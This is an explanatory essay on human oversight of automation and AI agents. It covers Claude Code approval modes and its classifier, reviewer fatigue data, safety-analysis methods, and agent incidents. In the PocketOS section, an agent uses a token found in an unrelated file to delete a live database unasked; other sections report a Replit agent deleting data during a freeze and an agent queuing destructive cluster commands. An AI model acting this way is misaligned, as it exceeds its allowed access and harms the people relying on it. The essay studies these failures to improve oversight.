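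Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price partly agree in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They use the term "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname of the Fitts list, for the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. But they point out that lawmakers also want people in these systems for reasons other than correcting errors. A person may be there to slow a decision down, to give reasons for it, or because people who are losing a benefit deserve to have a human hear them. An official who rarely catches an error may still do those things.

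Another answer is that oversight can work if designers and managers meet certain conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the right intentions. Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so other people should check them. These proposals resemble Green's in that he also wants institutions to do what a single official cannot.

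The strongest evidence for Green concerns people who must decide, case by case, whether to accept a recommendation. His objection is weaker where the person has another source of information, as Australian compliance officers did when they could demand payslips. But Robodebt also supports Green, because only a review with the power to refuse the scheme could have prevented it.

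## How is authority divided between people and AI agents?

People who use AI agents also have to accept or reject a machine's proposals one at a time, sometimes hundreds of times a day. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, works through a task in many steps without a person specifying each one. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses it to choose the next action. Each action, known as a *tool call*, might read a file, run a command, send an email or delete a database.

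### From approving everything to approving nothing

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers most of the usual ways of dividing control. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default to approve each command and file change. Users could instead write rules that allowed a whole class of actions, such as any command that runs a Python program. They could also put the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated area with no access to the rest of the computer, or switch off approval requests. In August, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and small-team users to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the *classifier*, decides whether an action may go ahead.

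| Arrangement | What happens | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent proposes a command and waits | 5 |
| Approving a class of actions | The agent runs anything the user's rule covers and asks about the rest | About 7 for what the rule covers, 5 for the rest |
| Approval by a classifier | A second model allows or blocks the action | About 7, falling to 5 after repeated blocks |
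| Reviewing afterwards | The agent finishes the work, and the user reads it before accepting it | 7 or 8 for the work, 5 for accepting it |
| Enforced limits | Other software refuses certain commands, whatever the model requests | None, because a limit restricts what the agent can do at any level |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files freely, and can edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at more length only about actions it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer method. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision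 returns to the user.

An agent can have different levels of authority for different actions. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, separate the authority to propose, execute, approve, redirect and stop. They consider an approval real only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and refuse. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person may be blamed for something they could not control.

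### Thirty-six seconds per request

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each agent makes 20 tool calls an hour, and the software sends one call in ten to a person. The agents make 1,000 calls an hour, so the person gets 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds.

Requests arrive unevenly, which makes it harder to keep up with them. A person who needs 30 seconds per request on average is busy for only five-sixths of the hour. But if requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of two and a half minutes before the person opens a request. The agents are idle during that wait, which gives the person a reason to hurry.

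A reviewer may need only thirty seconds to check a familiar command, but might need three minutes to work out whether a deletion will affect something else. At three minutes per request, one person can review 20 requests an hour, which is enough for ten agents. The company could hire five reviewers, or it could send only 2% of calls to its one reviewer. In the second case, the software that picks those 20 calls also decides the other 980, and its mistakes matter more than the reviewer's.

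Dangerous requests are also rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the software always sends those calls to the reviewer. The reviewer then sees one dangerous request an hour among 99 harmless ones, and would be right 99% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

### What users do with the requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company takes this as a sign that many are clicking out of habit, but the figure alone cannot show that, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. People can reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous, but the contrast suggests that they think harder about one large decision than about many small ones.

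Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some class of system commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

People seem to give AI agents more authority as they gain experience with them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, compared new and experienced users. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

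A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. The experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, so their higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean that they supervise more closely than new users. According to the study, Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

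### A planted command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring.

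Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The person reviewing requests from 50 agents would reach 50 requests in half an hour.

According to Anthropic's counts, the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

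Anthropic sells the product. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people guarding their own company's data would probably refuse more often. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At that time, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

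Anthropic's data from real use support the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

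Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame weak human oversight on the way companies build and deploy agents. They argue that agents are useful because they can handle tasks nobody has scripted, so developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand and somebody has to watch while an agent works. But the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them, and that person is usually trying to get their own work done too, so approval becomes a habit. Over time the person also does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, which they strengthen to the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

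AI agents add a feedback loop between approval and training. Companies often train language models on people's ratings, and judge agents partly by how often users approve of the results. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval even easier with the next version.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. The planted-command experiment supports the claim that attention fades within a session, but a rest might restore it. The claim that skills fade over months rests largely on studies of other uses of AI, such as one in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, and on programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its stated plan and assumed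 that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These habits let errors through, but they do not show that the programmers used to be better reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not measure it.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use agents, better evidence is scarce because most research on overseeing AI is either theory or controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study what people do at work.

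Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings, and they want companies to combine them.

| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation | Adopting the machine's answer |
| Choosing which decisions reach a person | The agent finishes a unit of work and submits all the changes together | Fatigue from many small requests |
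| Monitoring the review | Managers track review times, or plant known errors | Attention that fades unnoticed |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Loss of skill |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | Tiredness |
| Design of the job | The reviewer has no output target and gains nothing from approval | Pressure to approve |

Deliberate friction takes time, and the reviewer of 50 agents has 36 seconds for each request. A company that wants reviewers to write down a judgement first has to cut the number of requests drastically, so it needs to choose which decisions reach a person before it tries the other remedies. Planting errors also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a kind of workplace surveillance, and Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if engineers fake its failures.

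One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, so the user has to follow its plan while it is under way. The distinction is fair, but it does not rule out adaptation. Users who turn off the requests and interrupt when something looks wrong are adapting, though perhaps not safely.

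Another objection is that better-trained agents will not need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Their conclusion does not depend on agents failing often. In the earlier accident formula, a person can make a good machine less safe by overriding it wrongly, but a reviewer who wrongly refuses an agent's request usually causes only a delay, so keeping the reviewer mainly takes time and attention.

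### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's live database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when a login credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single delete command. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and all of it was gone in nine seconds. The next morning,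 customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The deletion was possible because the token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains, had authority over everything in the account. Crane says that Railway did not offer narrower tokens. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Either way, a token limited to domain settings could not have deleted the volume.

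Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion commands that a program sent directly took effect immediately. Railway has now applied the delay to both. It also recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions that doesn't match their actual cause. It does show that the rules were in the text the agent was working from. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit had similarly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.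 According to Fortune (2025), it had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

An approval request might not have saved PocketOS. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held live data. A user who thought the agent was working on the test copy could easily have approved the command.

### Obedient models, emergency brakes and undo buttons

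Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. The code takes precedence over the deploying company's policies, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, use only the access its task needs, and stop when its authorisation expires. Neither the deploying company nor the user can switch off these requirements for human control. A model must fail a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

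An agent that followed this code would have stopped at the mismatched credential and reported it. But the code is another set of written rules, and Microsoft has not yet trained any model on it. The company plans to revise the draft and start using it in 2027. It calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives cannot guarantee how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*.

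Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite position in an essay the following month, writing that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorized person halt a model mid-task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). He also wants companies to set a model's permissions outside the model, so that it cannot grant itself more, and to check high-impact recommendations with a separate model or another independent mechanism (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'*).

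An emergency brake, like the stop button in the EU's AI Act, would help against an agent that goes wrong over minutes or hours. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress. A classifier blocked the commands, but a person watching the queue could also have stopped them. At PocketOS, nobody could have stopped the agent in time. Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, for example with some records moved to a new database and the rest still in the old one, so the agent needs a safe state to stop in.

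Nadella's other proposal, permissions that the model cannot change, would have done more to protect PocketOS. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was at fault, but both want narrower tokens and more protection around destructive commands. Abdelwahab would make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Research on delegation leads Zheng and colleagues to a similar view, that people can freely hand over routine, reversible actions, but actions that are costly or hard to reverse may need stronger authorisation.

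Limits have a clear advantage over approvals because they work at any speed and do not depend on a person staying alert. Undo gives people more time. Railway's new delay would have given PocketOS 48 hours to notice, understand and reverse the deletion, and somebody there would probably have noticed within minutes, when the software stopped working.

Limits have weaknesses too. People have to set them and tend to choose whatever is easiest, as with Crane's token and the broad rules of Claude Code users. Anthropic finds that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because each new thing the agent needs to do requires another setting. A limit stops only what its designer thought of, and a tight one can block useful work, which tempts users to remove it.

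Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or letting an outsider copy a confidential file. Anthropic designed its auto mode classifier never to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can still ask a person to approve other irreversible actions, such as large payments. If that person gets no other requests, they may have time to read each one.

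## How can designers check that someone can intervene?

A reviewer with time to read a request still needs to be able to tell what the action would do and have a way to refuse it. Designers can check for these things before a system goes into service, in five steps:

1. List the actions by which each party, person or machine, could cause harm.
2. For each action, ask who can see it happening, who can stop it and who can reverse it.
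3. Compare the time available before the harm with the time a person needs.
4. Test the answer with ordinary operators.
5. Repeat the check after every change to the system.

Researchers have developed several methods for the first two steps, and nuclear engineers have long experience with the next two. An imaginary waterworks, where a pump adds disinfectant to a small tank of drinking water, can show how the steps fit together.

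### Listing the dangerous actions

Older safety methods focus on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they work back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. Both methods can miss an accident like the one at the English chemical plant, where the computer followed its instructions and nothing broke.

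System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, examines commands instead. In the method described in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The analyst next looks for situations in which each command would be dangerous, and finally for reasons a person or machine might give it in those situations, such as a false sensor reading.

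A command can be dangerous in four ways. The waterworks has examples of each, for both the computer that runs the pump and the operator.

| What goes wrong | Computer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | Does not stop the pump when the dose is too high | Does not press the stop button |
| The command does harm | Runs the pump when no water is flowing | Stops a healthy pump, so untreated water flows out |
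| The timing or order is wrong | Starts the pump before the water | Presses the button too late |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Keeps dosing past the target | Restarts the pump but switches it off before the dose recovers |

The operator's column includes wrong overrides, the *w* in the earlier accident formula, so an analyst who adds a stop button also has to list the harm it could do. A pilot's command can also become dangerous because a machine has blocked another command. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly that its weight switches did not register the ground, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

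STPA assumes the worst case, so the analyst lists a dangerous command even if a safeguard exists, and does not assume that the operator will catch it. By contrast, Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false MCAS activation when it rated that hazard for the 737 MAX. But STPA produces a long list with no ranking, and a company with a limited budget needs some estimate of which dangers matter most. FMEA does give a ranking, because it scores each failure by severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

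### Who can see it, stop it and reverse it?

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for checking whether each party, human or machine, can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. The designer breaks the work into small tasks and records in a table who could do each one alone, who could do it only unreliably or with help, and who could support whom. Wherever one party might help another, the table shows what information and controls the helper needs.

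At the waterworks, the operator can support the computer by noticing an overdose, but only with a display of the actual concentration. A light showing that the computer has ordered the pump to stop would repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island. The operator also needs a stop button that works even if the computer fails, and the computer should announce changes of pump speed so that an unexpected one stands out. To reverse an overdose, somebody also needs a valve that drains the tank, because stopping the pump does not remove disinfectant already in the water.

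Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. Their team won with 52 completed tasks, against 39 for the runner-up. In the five runs where the robot had to connect a hose, the operator gave 99% of the arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arms and moved individual joints for the other 1%. Without the control for individual joints, the team would have failed three of the five runs, so a designer who removed seldom-used controls would have caused those failures. The win is weaker evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in skill.

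A person may be able to do each task separately but not all of them at once. So designers also need to add up everything one person has to do in an emergency, including talking to colleagues and checking the machine. The best time to do this is before engineers build the equipment, because a company that finds the problem later may decide that redesign costs too much and rely on procedures and training instead.

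Jalaeian and colleagues provide something closer to a checklist. An evaluator scores a display from 1 to 5 on each of their fourteen rules. Besides deference to people, the rules require displays that make the machine's next action predictable and explain when it will change mode. One of the more demanding rules requires that people can see when the machine has misread the world, even if the machine cannot detect this itself. At the waterworks, a second concentration reading from a separate sensor would let people see such an error. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, and thirteen others then each tried a revised version on two technologies.

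Designers can use STPA to find dangerous commands, coactive design to identify what each party needs from the other, and the checklist to examine the display. None of these methods supplies the number of seconds. In the handbook's example of automatic brakes that come on too late after landing, the delay is given only as "TBD" (to be determined).

### The operator needs 55 seconds and has 40

Suppose the water normally contains 2 milligrams of disinfectant per litre, an alarm sounds at 4, and the water becomes harmful at 10. If the pump sticks at full speed, the concentration rises by 0.2 milligrams per litre every second. It reaches the harmful level after (10 − 2) ÷ 0.2 = 40 seconds.

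| Step | Seconds | Total since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The concentration reaches the alarm level | 10 | 10 |
| The operator hears the alarm and finds the right screen | 10 | 20 |
| The operator works out that the pump is stuck and the sensor is right | 20 | 40 |
| The operator decides to act and reaches the stop button | 10 | 50 |
| The pump runs down | 5 | 55 |

The water becomes harmful just as the operator understands the problem. By the time the pump stops, the concentration is 13. The operator has a working button, permission to use it and good information, but no control authority over this fault.

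An earlier alarm would not be enough, because the remaining steps would take 45 seconds even if it sounded the instant the pump stuck. Training might shorten the 20 seconds of diagnosis, and a rule to press the button first and diagnose later might remove most of it. With that rule, the designer would have to accept more unnecessary stops, which may be reasonable here because a few minutes without disinfectant do little harm.

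### Three repairs

The designer can slow the pump. At half speed, the water takes 80 seconds to become harmful. The alarm now takes 20 seconds to sound instead of 10, so the operator finishes after 65 seconds, with 15 to spare. But a slower pump may not keep up when the incoming water is unusually dirty, and too little disinfectant is also dangerous. Boeing accepted a similar limit when it redesigned MCAS, keeping the system's commands small enough for the pilot to overpower.

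The designer can add an independent cut-off, a second sensor with its own connection to the pump's power switch. If it trips at 7 milligrams per litre, 25 seconds after the fault, the pump stops at 30 seconds and the concentration peaks at 8. The cut-off's main weakness is anything it shares with the equipment it guards. If it fails once in every 100 times it is needed, it should prevent 99% of overdoses. But if one pump fault in ten comes from an electrical problem that also disables the cut-off, it prevents only about 89%, and nearly eleven times as many overdoses occur. Someone also has to test the cut-off regularly, since nobody will notice in normal operation that it has failed.

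Or the designer can let the computer decide whether to stop the pump. The computer compares the concentration with the amount of disinfectant pumped, detects within two seconds that the pump is stuck, shuts it down and alerts the operator. The concentration peaks at 5.4. This is the fastest repair and the only one that could also start a spare pump, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. It does not protect against faults caused by the computer itself, and the operator gets no practice at stopping the pump.

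| Design | Peak concentration (harmful at 10) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | |
| Pump at half speed | 8.5 | Too little disinfectant on bad days |
| Independent cut-off | 8 | Unnecessary stops, regular testing |
| Decision by the computer | 5.4 | Depends on the computer's diagnosis |

For this pump, the cut-off seems the best choice, because stopping the pump is nearly safe for several minutes and the device does not need to identify the fault. The operator keeps the slower decisions, such as whether to drain the tank and when to restart. A designer could also limit the total dose by feeding the pump from a container that holds too little to make the water harmful. However, staff would have to refill it often, and might eventually connect the pump to the main supply instead.

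### Timing real people

Nuclear engineers make the same comparison for reactors. An American standard listed by GlobalSpec sets criteria for deciding whether an operator may carry out a safety action or the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated a plant to estimate the time available. Sandia National Laboratories developed a method for the NRC to estimate the time needed, which treats diagnosis and action separately and uses data from simulators. Engineers can also set an alarm to leave enough time for the work that follows it. At one plant described in an NRC notice, they set a water tank's low-level alarm to leave time for more than ten manual actions.

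Designers have to measure the time available and the time needed from the same moment. One reviewer of a draft in NRC (2008) asked of a 30-minute limit, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The limit could have run from the start of the event or from its detection. At the waterworks, the operator has 40 seconds from the fault but only 30 from the alarm. A designer who compared the operator's 45-second response with the 40 seconds would calculate a shortfall of 5 seconds instead of 15.

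Draft NRC guidance on fires calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the manual actions as far as possible. Participants should resemble the people who will do the job, including new staff and the night shift, and some should face the fault while busy with something else. Boeing's three-second assumption shows the danger of relying on test pilots.

Designers also need to estimate how often operators will be too slow, which the average time doesn't show. If twenty operators all stop the half-speed pump in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A designer who needs a lower rate than that has to run many more tests or leave a wider margin.

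Designers also need to know how people actually work. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from the consultancy Human Reliability, describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medicines without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but experienced nurses often judged that waiting was more dangerous than giving a low-risk drug. A system built from the official rules could have blocked them. The nurses did not want to tell managers, because they expected managers to forbid the practice. A test run by managers might therefore have missed it.

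### Warnings and practice

Some faults develop slowly enough for a machine to warn the operator before it reaches its limit. If the waterworks pump wears out over several days, the computer can report that it has to run the pump faster and faster to deliver the same dose, which gives the operator days to respond. The autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 gave no such warning as it neared the limit of how far it could move the controls.

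Each extra warning makes the others easier to ignore. If the computer gives 20 warnings a week and only one a year matters, the operator sees about 1,040 warnings for each important one. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they intrude, from least to most: showing information, highlighting it, recommending an action, interrupting the work, and taking over. They advise designers to be conservative. A slow drift might need only a highlighted reading, while the stuck pump justifies an interruption.

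Practising manual control keeps operators able to take over, but their mistakes affect the real process. If operators run the pump by hand for 15 minutes of every eight-hour shift and make dosing errors five times as often as the computer does, total errors rise by about an eighth. The practice may be worth the extra errors if it prevents a serious accident, but may not be if the cut-off already handles emergencies. A simulator avoids this risk but costs money, and operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

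Giving several people a stop button makes a quick stop more likely. Leveson and Thomas note that it also spreads responsibility, since each person may assume another will act. More buttons also mean more mistaken stops. Designers can limit the damage by letting anyone stop the pump but requiring a second person's agreement to restart it or disable the cut-off.

### Do these methods find problems earlier?

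Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that analysts can start while a system is only a concept, when changes are cheap. They have an obvious interest in the method, but others have reported successes too. According to slides by Kim, two people spent three months analysing an American missile defence system that had already been through the standard methods, and found so many flaws that its deployment was delayed by six months. Teikari's review for the Finnish research centre VTT reports that, in some systems, STPA found faults that traditional methods had missed.

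Controlled comparisons are less favourable. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system.

| Method | Share of all the safety requirements found | Average time |
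|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements, but it took longer, contrary to the claim that it is cheaper. The students were beginners, and there were only three group reports for each method. No method found even half of the requirements that the three found together, which is a good reason to use more than one.

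In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) had one researcher apply each method to a car's collision-avoidance system. The results were similar, although STPA described the causes in more detail, and the two lists had no human-error hazard in common. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not respond. An intervention check should examine that response. The lack of shared human-error hazards may reflect how the analysts drew the boundary of the system more than it reflects either method, since an analyst who leaves the driver outside the boundary will not ask whether the driver has time to act.

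These experiments counted findings on paper and did not track any system in service. They suggest that STPA will give designers longer lists of hazards, but they don't show how many accidents the longer lists prevent.

### After every change

A change that looks like a pure improvement can remove someone's ability to intervene. Johnson and colleagues found this when they automated part of the hose task with a script, a recorded sequence of robot movements. The robot could not tell whether it had gripped the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, they let the operator see each step in advance, and then added ways to change, repeat or skip steps. In the competition, only half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time.

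The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016) likewise calls for review of even a small modification to a nuclear plant if it changes people's role, tasks, timing or workload. At the waterworks, a more powerful pump would shorten the 40 seconds, and giving the operator a second tank to watch might lengthen the 55. Neither change affects the stop button, so an inspector who checked only that the button worked would approve both.

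AI systems can change faster than a plant can. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule that safeguards must match the abilities of the model in use. If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, its operators must strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be the hardest to correct, because AI and people can work at such different speeds. A company that replaces its agent with a faster one therefore needs to repeat the time comparison, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.
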